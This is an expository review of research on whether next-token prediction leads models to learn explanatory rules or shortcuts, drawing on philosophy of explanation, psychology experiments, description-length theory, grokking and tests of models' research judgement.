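The first test of the idea used artificial data containing 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks with more neurons or more training data solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each puzzle quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

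The pattern was less clear in real text, where the loss on most tokens fell at several points as the Pythia models got larger. This suggests that several pieces of knowledge contribute to each prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training.

The reply works for the physical law in the example, since a large enough model with enough data should learn it eventually. But in Michaud and colleagues' theory, the training needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the law would take 10,000 times as much training as the spelling habit. The theory also implies that a model would learn the law no sooner than equally rare trivia that saves as many bits, such as how the members of one internet forum sign their posts.

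### Problems and reach

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, once told a group of physics students to observe carefully and write down what they saw. They asked what he wanted them to observe, which illustrated his view that inquiry starts from a problem. He thought knowledge grows when people guess at solutions and then try to refute them. Under prediction training, the students would observe everything and give each thing attention in proportion to its frequency in the data.

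The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's view. He argues that a good explanation accounts for what we see through things we don't see, and that it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin it. One of his examples is the Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess grieves for her absent daughter. A different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The details of the modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, can't be changed so freely.

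A Greek farmer could predict the local seasons as well from a calendar as from the tilt of the Earth's axis, but only the tilt implies that Australia has summer in December. Deutsch uses the term "reach" for an explanation's capacity to solve problems other than the one that prompted it. Newton's law of gravity has more reach than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because it also covers tides and falling stones.

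In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but explain nothing. It could tell engineers how a proposed spaceship would fly, but they would still have to design the ship. With unlimited time, they could find a working design by trying designs at random and asking the oracle about each one. But there are far too many possible designs to search this way, and an explanation of why the last one failed helps engineers choose the next. The argument is therefore strongest when a learner's time is limited, as it is for all real learners.

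#### The argument applied to language models

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, applies this position to machine learning. He defines explanatory knowledge as knowledge that comes from solving problems by conjecture, criticism and correction. It must also support reasoning about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise, and explain observations by proposing mechanisms that nobody observes directly. He then defines intelligence as efficiency in creating such knowledge, and competence as the ability to use it.

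By these definitions, many modern AI systems "possess high competence but low intelligence". Thomas accepts that they can absorb vast amounts of explanatory knowledge in training, but he objects that people made those explanations, and that a loss based on the next token gives the systems no way to make their own.

Thomas supports this with an argument about which hypotheses a model can represent. The architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length together fix the set of possible hypotheses. Training selects one hypothesis from this set but never adds any, so he compares a language model to a pocket calculator in this respect.

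The comparison proves little, because a fixed set can be enormous. Solomonoff's universal predictor uses a fixed set that contains every program. A model with a fixed vocabulary can write a new theory, as a person can with 26 letters. It is harder to say whether the model would recognise which of its theories deserved attention.

In the sequel, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), an explanation includes predictions but also specifies what would change and what would stay the same if someone intervened. Thomas suggests that the right level of description may be the coarsest one at which people can act and still predict the results, even when many details differ. For example, an epidemiologist can slow a disease by reducing contact between people, without modelling every infected cell. Average loss does not measure whether people can act on a description.

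Both papers set out the position through definitions and theory, without testing it. Thomas describes the definitions as proposed conventions and leaves experiments for later work.

### Do people want more than accurate predictions?

In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, the psychologists Kon and Lombrozo tested whether wanting an explanation differs from wanting to predict. They had adults study eight invented creatures, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. Snout direction matched diet every time, up for flies and down for crabs. Habitat was easier to notice but matched diet for only six creatures, because one fly-eater lived in water and one crab-eater lived on land.

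For half the participants, both exceptions were newborns, which were green and sat in a nest. These participants could predict every diet from habitat by reversing the rule for newborns, so they did not need the snout rule. For the other half, the exceptions had nothing in common. Within each group, some people had to explain why each creature ate what it did, while others wrote down their thoughts.

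Overall, explaining made people more likely to find the snout rule (p = 0.03, where p is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if explaining made no difference). Predictable exceptions didn't significantly weaken this effect. Kon and Lombrozo conclude that people who explain look for simple patterns without exceptions, even when they can already predict perfectly.

The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Among participants who saw the newborns, the critical group, the effect of explaining was not significant on its own (p = 0.17). In a second experiment, where people guessed each diet and received feedback, the same comparison gave p = 0.10, with only 103 participants left after attention checks. People also rated habitat as a better explanation when its exceptions were predictable, so predictive accuracy did matter to them.

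Both rules predicted all eight diets, so no one had to give up accuracy for a better explanation. The snout rule was shorter, so a learner that minimised the length of the rule plus the bits needed to encode its errors would choose it too. The experiments are therefore evidence that people look for more than low prediction error, but they are compatible with a preference for compression.

*Seeking Ideal Explanations in a Non-Ideal World* (Kon and Lombrozo) reports a follow-up with 1,293 participants, half of whom saw items that no single feature sorted perfectly. An obvious rule covered 8 of 12 items and a subtle one covered 10. About 15% of those who explained found the subtle rule, compared with 9% of the others (p = 0.05). Kon and Lombrozo added participants after an inconclusive first sample, which makes that p-value less reliable. Here the subtle rule was also the better predictor, so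 looking for an explanation seems to have helped people predict.

Noisy data may widen the gap between how well a model predicts and how well it explains. Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023) argue in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* that this gap is unavoidable when researchers fit large models with few theoretical commitments to limited samples of highly variable human behaviour.

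### Do predictors track the wrong thing?

Liu (2026) claims to have proved, in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, that prediction training can lead a model to track a system's environment instead of the system itself, and that using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. If so, prediction training would favour the wrong rules as well as fail to rank the right ones.

His main example has two quantities that change over time, the system s and the environment e:

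- next s = 0.05 s − 0.90 e + noise of variance 0.05
- next e = 0.98 e + noise of variance 0.10

The model must summarise both in a single number, y = a·s + b·e, where a² + b² = 1. It then predicts the next y from the current one. Its average squared error is

V(1 − r²),

where V is the variance of y and r is the correlation between one value of y and the next. A summary can therefore have a low error because its next value is easy to predict (r is near 1 or −1) or because it barely changes (V is small).

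Liu finds the lowest error by mixing the two quantities almost equally. Working through his equations gives these figures, including a fourth summary that he does not consider:

| Summary | Variance | Prediction error | Variance removed by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92.5% |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96.0% |
| Lowest error (0.72 s + 0.69 e) | 0.0742 | 0.0740 | 0.2% |
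| Largest share removed (−0.48 s + 0.88 e) | 4.44 | 0.117 | 97.4% |

The summary with the lowest error is almost completely unpredictable. Guessing its average value every time would give an error of 0.0742, and using the current value reduces this only to 0.0740. It has the lowest error because it is nearly constant. Since s tends to move in the opposite direction to e, adding them in nearly equal amounts cancels most of the movement. Liu notes in the supplement that the best direction for prediction is also essentially the one with the smallest variance.

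This example also contradicts part of the theorem it is meant to prove. According to the main text's version of the theorem, the best summary gives more weight to the environment than to the system, but here the environment's weight is 0.69 and the system's is 0.72. The formal version in the supplement states only that the best summary differs from the system alone.

The same scoring problem affects Liu's result with up to 100 environment variables, where the best summary left out the system entirely. An environment variable that keeps 98% of its value at each step gets the same score as one that keeps 30%, because both have noise of variance 0.10. Yet prediction removes 96% of the first variable's variance and only 9% of the second's.

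#### What remains of the claim

A fairer score is the share of variance that prediction removes. The last row of the table shows that the best summary by this score gives more weight to the environment, so a weaker version of the claim holds. But the environment is useful here because it drives the system. The next value of s depends 18 times as strongly on e as on s itself. Predicting the next s from s alone gives an error of 0.174, while predicting it from e alone gives an error of about 0.050, which is all noise.

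A model that tracks e has therefore found the main cause of s. Liu counts this as a causal failure because his measure, "causal fidelity", is the share of the model's sensitivity that goes to the variable he calls the system. The same model would pass if he swapped the names of the two variables.

Liu also trained 2,695 small neural networks on similar problems and measured their fidelity, which is 1 if a network responds only to the system and 0 if it responds only to the environment. The average was 0.49, so the networks responded about equally to both on average. Only 2.5% scored above 0.70 and 0.6% below 0.30, so few came close to ignoring either one.

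Another experiment seems to link the problem to brittleness. Liu trained networks on an oscillator pushed by a drifting force, then changed how the force behaved, including doubling its noise. The median error of networks that predicted both the oscillator and the force rose by a factor of 1.82, while networks that predicted only the oscillator were unaffected.

The additional noise can explain this difference. In relative units, the noise variance stays at 0.09 for the oscillator but rises from 0.04 to 0.16 for the other variable. If the reported error counts both variables equally, even a perfect predictor's error would rise from 0.13 to 0.25, or 1.92-fold. If the predictor were tested on the oscillator alone, its error would not rise. The result is therefore not evidence that tracking the environment made the networks brittle.

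It remains true that a model with room for only one number keeps whichever most reduces its error, and that the loss carries no information about which variable a person cares about. A model with room for two numbers could keep both. Liu extends his argument to language models, but they can't lower their loss by choosing a nearly constant target, because the text fixes which token comes next. He also proposes that models learn which variables matter from post-training.

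### Human judgements in the training text

Language models may get some of this information before post-training, because people write down what they consider important. Textbooks give Newton's laws a chapter and omit many other regularities. Referees recommend some papers and reject others, and historians explain why a discovery changed a field. To predict how the sentence "The most important open question in this field is" continues, a model has to learn what people in that field value.

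This partly answers the arithmetic about the physical law. People write more about what interests them, so a law they find useful appears in text more often than an equally true but useless regularity. A model could also learn judgements of worth as facts about people, just as it learns their tastes in food. Log loss wouldn't rank rules by worth, but the model could still predict which rules people would rank highly.

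However, a model that imitates such judgements learns what people have valued, which may differ from what will solve the next problem. It also has to extend those judgements to ideas that nobody has reviewed. Several groups have tested whether models can do this, mostly using research ideas.

### Tests of research judgement

The leading models in these tests had gone through post-training, so their failures don't show what prediction alone can teach. The tests are better evidence about whether the many human judgements in text have been enough so far to teach models which rules matter.

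*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how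 well each one answered it.

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. General capability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

The researchers' own judgements also often differed, with an estimated agreement between them of only 53% before discussion and filtering. If experts disagree this much, their writing may give a model little consistent judgement to learn from. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

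*TastyBench* uses citations instead of expert opinions. Near-frontier models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, though the paper suggests that citation speed may be a poor measure of a project's worth.

Other tests have models do research work instead of judging it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the models' work by the standards they apply to people. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65%.

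*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability, met the standard for employees. But Epoch AI's tasks also require models to gather context and use tools, so a low score doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgement.

The largest of these tests suggests that models learn some judgements of worth better than others. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in total, and compared these with the papers researchers in the same area published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, but their ability to find the directions a field would pursue was better than their ability to choose concrete approaches.

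That pattern fits the idea that models learn worth from text, since researchers often state in their papers which questions are important, while a good approach to a new question may not have been written down yet. A field can overlook good ideas, so matching what it did next is an imperfect test of whether an idea is good. But when experts reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, they judged the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper to be the worst, so these were probably weaker ideas rather than good ones the field had missed.

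## Whether a preference for simple rules finds the true one

When several rules fit the data equally well, a learner needs another basis for choosing between them. An old proposal is to choose the simplest. Kon and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that people do something like this when they look for explanations, and Solomonoff's universal predictor gives shorter programs more weight. But a shortcut is sometimes simpler than the rule people had in mind.

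### The shortest rule that fits

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse a learner that always takes the shortest rule. They fix a language for writing rules down, so that every rule has a description length in bits. Among the rules that give the right answer on every training example, the learner picks the one with the shortest description. Suppose the n training examples come independently from one source and their labels contain no noise. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new cases from that source is at most

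(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of the true rule in bits. For a rule of 200 bits and 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most 1.4% with 99% confidence.

The proof relies on the fact that an inaccurate rule is unlikely to fit many random examples. A rule that is wrong on 5% of cases has about a one in 29,000 chance of fitting 200 of them. There are at most 2^k rules with descriptions of k bits or fewer, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any short, inaccurate rule fits them all. The true rule fits the data, so the learner never has to pick a rule longer than L.

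Under this bound, making a learner much more flexible raises the limit on its error rate only slightly. If a developer replaces a specialised set of rules with one a million times as large, and treats all the rules in each set as equally simple, each rule's description gets about 20 bits longer. In the example, that raises the limit by 0.14 percentage points. This is one reason to build general networks and use data to select the rule.

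### A list that is shorter than the rule

The bound doesn't promise that the learner finds the true rule, because it limits only the average error on one source.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true rule accepts a string if it consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The learner sees every string of up to four digits, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits perfectly. This list can take fewer bits than a procedure that checks the order of the digits and compares the two counts. When it does, a learner that prefers short rules will choose the list and reject 000111 and every longer string it should accept.

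The training data here have no gaps within their range, and the labels have no errors. The list makes no mistakes on strings of up to four digits, so the bound also holds, but it doesn't apply to longer strings.

### Why a shorter shortcut must use irrelevant context

Yang and colleagues study the same problem in models that solve a calculation in steps. One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 gives 7. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all these steps into one text and can read everything written so far. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it and passes back only the answer. While it squares 4, its context doesn't show that the 4 came from doubling 2 or that an addition will follow.

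Yang and colleagues prove that a Transformer reading the full text can do anything the recursive model can, with only a constant factor more parameters. It picks out the current subproblem and then applies the recursive model's rule. Its error bound for new cases from the same source is therefore worse by at most roughly that factor.

Their main theorem concerns what happens when the surrounding text changes. It assumes that the right next token depends only on the current subproblem. If a rule that reads the full context fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits while reading only the subproblem, then the full-context rule gets at least one training subproblem right in its original surroundings but wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

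Suppose the shorter rule produced the same answers when given each subproblem alone. Then it would fit the data using only the subproblem. But it is shorter than the shortest rule that does this, which is a contradiction. So it must be using something in the surrounding text, even though that text has no bearing on the right answer.

The theorem doesn't establish that a shorter shortcut exists in any particular dataset. Yang and colleagues also construct an example showing that a full-context learner can pick a context-dependent rule that isn't shorter. The recursive model also gets help from its designers, because the software around it decides what counts as the current subproblem and therefore what the model can ignore. The description length doesn't include that decision.

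### Nested arithmetic beyond the training length

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer Transformers of about 10 million parameters by prediction alone on worked calculations like the one above. Some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression can produce a very long calculation. The training calculations had at most 595 tokens, but some test calculations were much longer.

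| Length of calculation, relative to the training limit | Accuracy with full context | Accuracy with current subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6% or more | 99.6% or more |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Shortcuts may not be the cause of this huge gap. Both models use a separate learned marker for each position in the text, and the full-context model's markers beyond position 595 were never trained. It could have learned the right rule and still failed on longer texts, as probably happened to the Transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues tested on longer sequences. The recursive model restarts its position count in each new context, and no context in training exceeded 115 tokens. Longer contexts similarly explain part of its decline. On the longest calculations, its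 accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0% when Yang and colleagues kept only those whose contexts all fitted within 115 tokens.

Another experiment avoids this problem by planting shortcuts without making the calculations longer. In one version, the model first computes a hidden digit z, then squares it twice and adds another number. During training, the added number is always chosen so that the final answer equals z. If z is 7, squaring twice gives 1, the added number is 6, and the answer is 7 again. A model that can see the whole text can therefore copy z. In the test, the added number is random. If it is 2 instead of 6, the right answer is 3, but a model that copies will still answer 7.

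The full-context model copied z in 92.7% of test cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model, which couldn't see z at the last step, was right in 87.3%. Across six planted shortcuts, accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7% for the full-context model and from 86.0% to 99.7% for the recursive model. The full-context model gave the shortcut's answer in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases, so its errors were mostly not random. In one version, the answer was yes or no, and the shortcut was whether the answer fell at an even or odd position in the text. The full-context model was right in only 9.7% of those cases, far worse than guessing.

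These results show that a network will learn a shortcut that works on every training example, even when it could have learned the rule. They don't show how often ordinary data contain such shortcuts. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the length of what either network had learned, so ease of learning, rather than length, may explain the shortcuts. Hiding the context worked only because it hid the shortcut. In trial versions where the recursive model could work out z from its input, it could learn the same shortcut, and Yang and colleagues left those versions out of the comparison.

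### Do trained networks choose the shortest rule?

The shortest-rule learner is an idealisation. Ordinary training reduces the loss and often adds a penalty on large weights, but a small weight isn't necessarily a simple one. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compare 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is smaller but takes more bits to write as a fraction. Small weights could still store a lot of memorised data in their later digits.

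One experiment penalised length during training by minimising the combined length, in bits, of the network and the encoded data. Gradient descent can't minimise this score because the number of bits doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so the experiment used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The starting population included one network that already had the exact rule.

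One task was the language of a's and b's that Reizinger and colleagues also used. The exact network took 139 bits to describe. When the search penalised length, it found a network of the same size with almost the lowest possible test loss. When it minimised only the loss, it found a network of 430 bits. This network was 291 bits longer but encoded the 500 training strings in only 44 fewer bits. It also assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurs in the test strings, which makes its log loss on them infinite.

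Gradient descent also drifted away from the exact rule when it started there, but not far. On the a's and b's, test loss rose from 0.1% to 0.2% above the lowest possible value. On matched parentheses with penalties on the weights, the gap rose from 0.8% to between 4% and 5%.

Earlier work had similar results. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) obtained networks for several such languages that were small enough to prove correct on inputs of any length. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that the correct LSTM for a simple language was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with common safeguards against overfitting, but was an optimum of description length.

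Penalising length can still favour the wrong rule. For a language with two kinds of nested brackets, Abudy and colleagues had an exact network that took 490 bits to describe. Their main search instead chose a 327-bit network whose test loss was 2% above the lowest possible. This network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, and its own description was 163 bits shorter. At that rate, the exact network would give the shorter total only after about 9,300 strings. As with the noisy equations of Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, a simpler wrong rule can score better until there are enough data.

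### ABA and ABB

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied ordinary training with no penalty for length. They trained Transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to continue abstract patterns. Given "cat dog cat sun hat", the model should answer "sun", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. Given "cat dog dog sun hat", it should answer "hat", because they follow ABB. The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens, selected at random each time.

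A model could get these right in more than one way, so Li and Webb looked for internal activity that encoded the pattern regardless of the tokens. For each pattern, they averaged the network's internal activity over 1,000 prompts at the third token, where the patterns first differ. Both sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the difference between the two averages reflects only the pattern.

They then gave the network new ABA prompts and added this difference to its activity at the third token in every layer. If the network uses a general code for the pattern, it should now answer as if the prompt had been ABB, with "hat" instead of "sun". The flip rate is the share of ABA and ABB prompts on which the answer switches to the one that fits the other pattern.

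| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | Near 0% (200 prompts) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens), 5% (100 tokens) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 patterns) | 95% (10 patterns) |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |

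The networks with only 200 prompts also failed on new prompts, so they had overfitted. The networks with 100 tokens, or with every token tied to a role, also had low flip rates, but they solved new prompts from the same source almost perfectly. An ordinary test would not have distinguished them from the networks with high flip rates. The result for ten patterns is harder to compare with the others because those patterns were five tokens long instead of three.

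#### Swapping the roles

In the last row of the table, "tied to a role" means that a token appeared in training only as an A or only as a B. If every token is tied, the third token is enough to identify the pattern. When it is an A token, the pattern must be ABA, so the network doesn't need to compare it with the first two. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by swapping the roles, so that all the A tokens became B tokens and vice versa. After the swap, only the pattern rule still gives the right answer.

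Networks trained with every token tied to a role failed this test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens. With larger vocabularies, networks passed no matter how many tokens were tied. In both cases, the shortcut had no exceptions in the training data.

Description length could explain this. The shortcut must record each token's role, which takes at least one bit per token, or 100 bits for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for one of 10,000. The rule that compares the third token with the first two is the same length for both vocabularies. But for a given number of prompts, each token in the larger vocabulary also appears a hundredth as often, so the network would learn its role more slowly even if it had no preference for short rules.

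#### Architecture hardly mattered

Li and Webb then removed features of the Transformer that seemed useful for handling abstract patterns. They gave each position its own weights in part of the network, merged three sets of weights that attention normally keeps separate, or replaced the way attention compares tokens. With 10,000 tokens, the flip rate stayed at 100% for the first two changes and averaged about 90% for the third. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, twice as many as the Transformer.

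A repeat of the experiment used a task in which the model had to remember which attribute belonged to which of two people. The flip rate again rose with vocabulary size, from 23% with 5 tokens to nearly 100% with larger vocabularies. A network without attention again did as well as a Transformer.

These results make it hard to argue that the Transformer's design produces abstract rules. But the tasks used short, fixed-length inputs, which suit a plain network. Architecture made a large difference in Mészáros and colleagues' tests on artificial languages and in the work on planetary orbits described in the next section. The flip rate is also a less precise measure for the plain network, because Li and Webb had to add the difference to its whole internal state rather than at one token. They say it is still unclear how such a network implements the pattern.

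### Grokking

Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when a network first solved the task reliably. In networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued far beyond that point. These networks had first fitted the data in some other way and later switched to the general rule.

This resembles grokking, in which a model solves new examples only long after it has fit the training examples. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2021, and it also appeared in Sheppard and colleagues' arithmetic test.

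Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the examples and develops quickly, while the other computes the general rule and develops slowly but needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore gradually shifts the network towards the rule. Memorising requires larger weights with each new example, but the rule doesn't because it already covers new examples. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

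Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two previously unreported effects, then found both. A network that had already learned the rule went back to memorising when they trained it further on a much smaller dataset. When the dataset was near the critical size, accuracy on new examples rose late and only partway, to 83% in one case.

Later work has connected the switch to simplicity and model size. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports that networks' internal representations become simpler as accuracy on new examples rises, but presents compression only as a hypothesis about the cause. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests whether the speeds at which networks memorise and generalise predict the model size at which grokking begins.

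The switch in Li and Webb's networks differs from ordinary grokking in two ways. Accuracy on new prompts was already high before the switch, so only the intervention revealed it. Li and Webb also trained the networks without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues' explanation can't apply as it stands, and something else must have favoured the general rule.

Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, the standard network of 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate did not rise until about 6.5 times as far into training. A network of half a million parameters took longer to solve the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the other solution. If so, extra capacity can delay learning a rule by allowing the network to learn a shortcut.

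### Does variety make the rule the shorter description?

The list of accepted strings and the experiments on ABA and ABB suggest a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A shortcut often works by listing cases, so its description gets longer as the data become more varied, while the rule stays the same length. A preference for short descriptions would then favour the shortcut when the data vary little and the rule when they vary a lot.

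Suppose that writing out a string takes one bit per digit and that the general rule takes 60 bits. A list of the accepted strings of up to 4 digits takes 6 bits, and a list of those of up to 14 digits takes 56, so the list is the shorter description up to that point. Once the data include strings of 16 digits, the list takes 72 bits and the rule is shorter. The learner then gets strings of every length right, because a rule that stopped at 16 would have to state that limit and would be longer.

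A similar count is consistent with the effect of vocabulary size on the flip rate. With 50 tokens, there are 4,900 possible three-token examples of ABA or ABB, and each appears about 400 times in 2 million training prompts. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million, and a network sees at most 1% of them. Memorising the examples would therefore work with 50 tokens but not with 10,000.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tested this idea quantitatively in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In one of their tasks, each of D urns had its own mixture of coloured balls. Every training sequence listed balls drawn from one urn, and a Transformer had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the D mixtures and infer which urn the balls came from, or it could estimate the mixture by counting the colours so far, which works for any urn. Memorising gives a lower loss on the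 training urns, but a description of that strategy has to include all D mixtures.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a weighing of the two strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general strategies, estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The constants α, β and γ were fitted to the behaviour of some of the networks.

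The formula predicted where a network's behaviour would fall between the two strategies, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across three kinds of task. The networks memorised when there were few urns and used the general method when there were many.

But the formula also implies a drift from the general method to memorising, the reverse of grokking, and the experiments confirmed it. Because memorising has the lower loss, its advantage accumulates with N until it outweighs the general method's shorter length. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first used the general method and later switched to memorising. The time before this switch grew faster than the number of urns. Wider networks memorised more, as if they put less weight on simplicity.

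Whether longer training helps the model learn the rule may therefore depend on whether the shortcut predicts better than the rule does. In classic grokking, both fit the training examples, and a preference for simplicity can eventually determine which one the model uses. In the urn task, memorising always predicts slightly better on the training urns, so enough training favours it. Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits are a more extreme case, because colour predicted the noisy labels much better than the digit did.

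#### The right kind of variety

Other studies also find that varied data favour general methods. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks and fell steadily with 100. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses Transformers that can either search the earlier text for a matching token and copy what followed it, or copy from a fixed position. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises that result as a sharp transition between the two methods, with the models copying from a fixed position when the data have little variety.

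But more data of the same kind may not help. Yang and colleagues describe a task with two marked points, which are directly opposite each other on one ring in the positive examples and on two separate rings in the negative ones. A learner can succeed just by checking whether the points are connected. A million more pairs, with rings of every size, would not make that shortcut any longer to state. Only examples with points that are connected but not opposite would rule it out.

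In a standard language test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as the object of a verb. The model must then interpret sentences where such a phrase is the subject, like "The pizza in the oven burned". Small Transformers usually fail, and earlier researchers often blamed the architecture. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that the training sentences contain many different words but very few ways of building a noun phrase. When they added other kinds of noun phrase, the same architecture did better on the unfamiliar sentences.

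### When more variety makes rules harder to learn

Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, found that a different kind of variety had the opposite effect. They created artificial worlds in which each type of action is possible only under certain conditions and has a fixed effect on the world's state. They then trained a small language model to predict the complete state after an action. The model saw only an arbitrary name for each action, so it had to learn the effects from examples.

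One version of the model learned 5 types of action and another learned 20, including the same 5. On the same 200 questions about the shared actions, the first was 98.7% accurate and the second 47.7%, although the rules for those actions had not changed. In a similar test on computer code, with a single run of each version, accuracy in predicting a program's next operation fell from 92.6% to 79.0%.

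Both versions received the same total amount of training. The model with 20 actions had four times as many rules to learn and, if the examples were spread evenly, about a quarter as much practice on each shared action. Seeing one rule in more situations is different, because it lengthens a list of cases without lengthening the rule.

Long and colleagues tested that kind of variety separately by increasing the number of distinct situations from 50 to 1,600 while keeping the 20 types of action and the amount of training fixed. Accuracy in predicting the next state rose from 20.8% to 46.3%, although the model saw each situation less often. Variety in the number of steps helped too. Models trained on sequences of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions predicted the final state correctly 99.0% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for models trained only on sequences of 16. The models trained only on sequences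 of 16 did almost as well as the others at that length but much worse on short sequences.

It is less obvious why ten patterns helped Li and Webb's networks when 20 actions hurt this model. One plausible reason is that all ten patterns depend on checking whether two tokens are the same, so practice on one also helps with the others. The actions had separate conditions and effects, so learning one may have done little for the rest. If so, adding rules helps when they share a mechanism and otherwise divides the training between them.

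Long and colleagues used a post-trained model with half a billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. In a related test, models had to identify which actions were possible. Accuracy fell as the number of action types increased, including in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but it fell less in these than in the small model. Training each version until it stopped improving would show whether the shared rules become harder to learn or only take longer.

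## Whether a model that predicts orbits learns Newton's law

In the experiments on patterns, urns and actions, researchers made up the rules. Planetary motion has real ones, at two levels of generality. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which made very accurate predictions possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun:

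F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet circling one star, both accounts give the same path. But Newton's law has more of what Deutsch calls reach, since it also covers rockets and systems of three stars.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of rule a network learns from predicting orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' weak pull on one another. They recorded the positions every week or every six months. Each coordinate could range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token.

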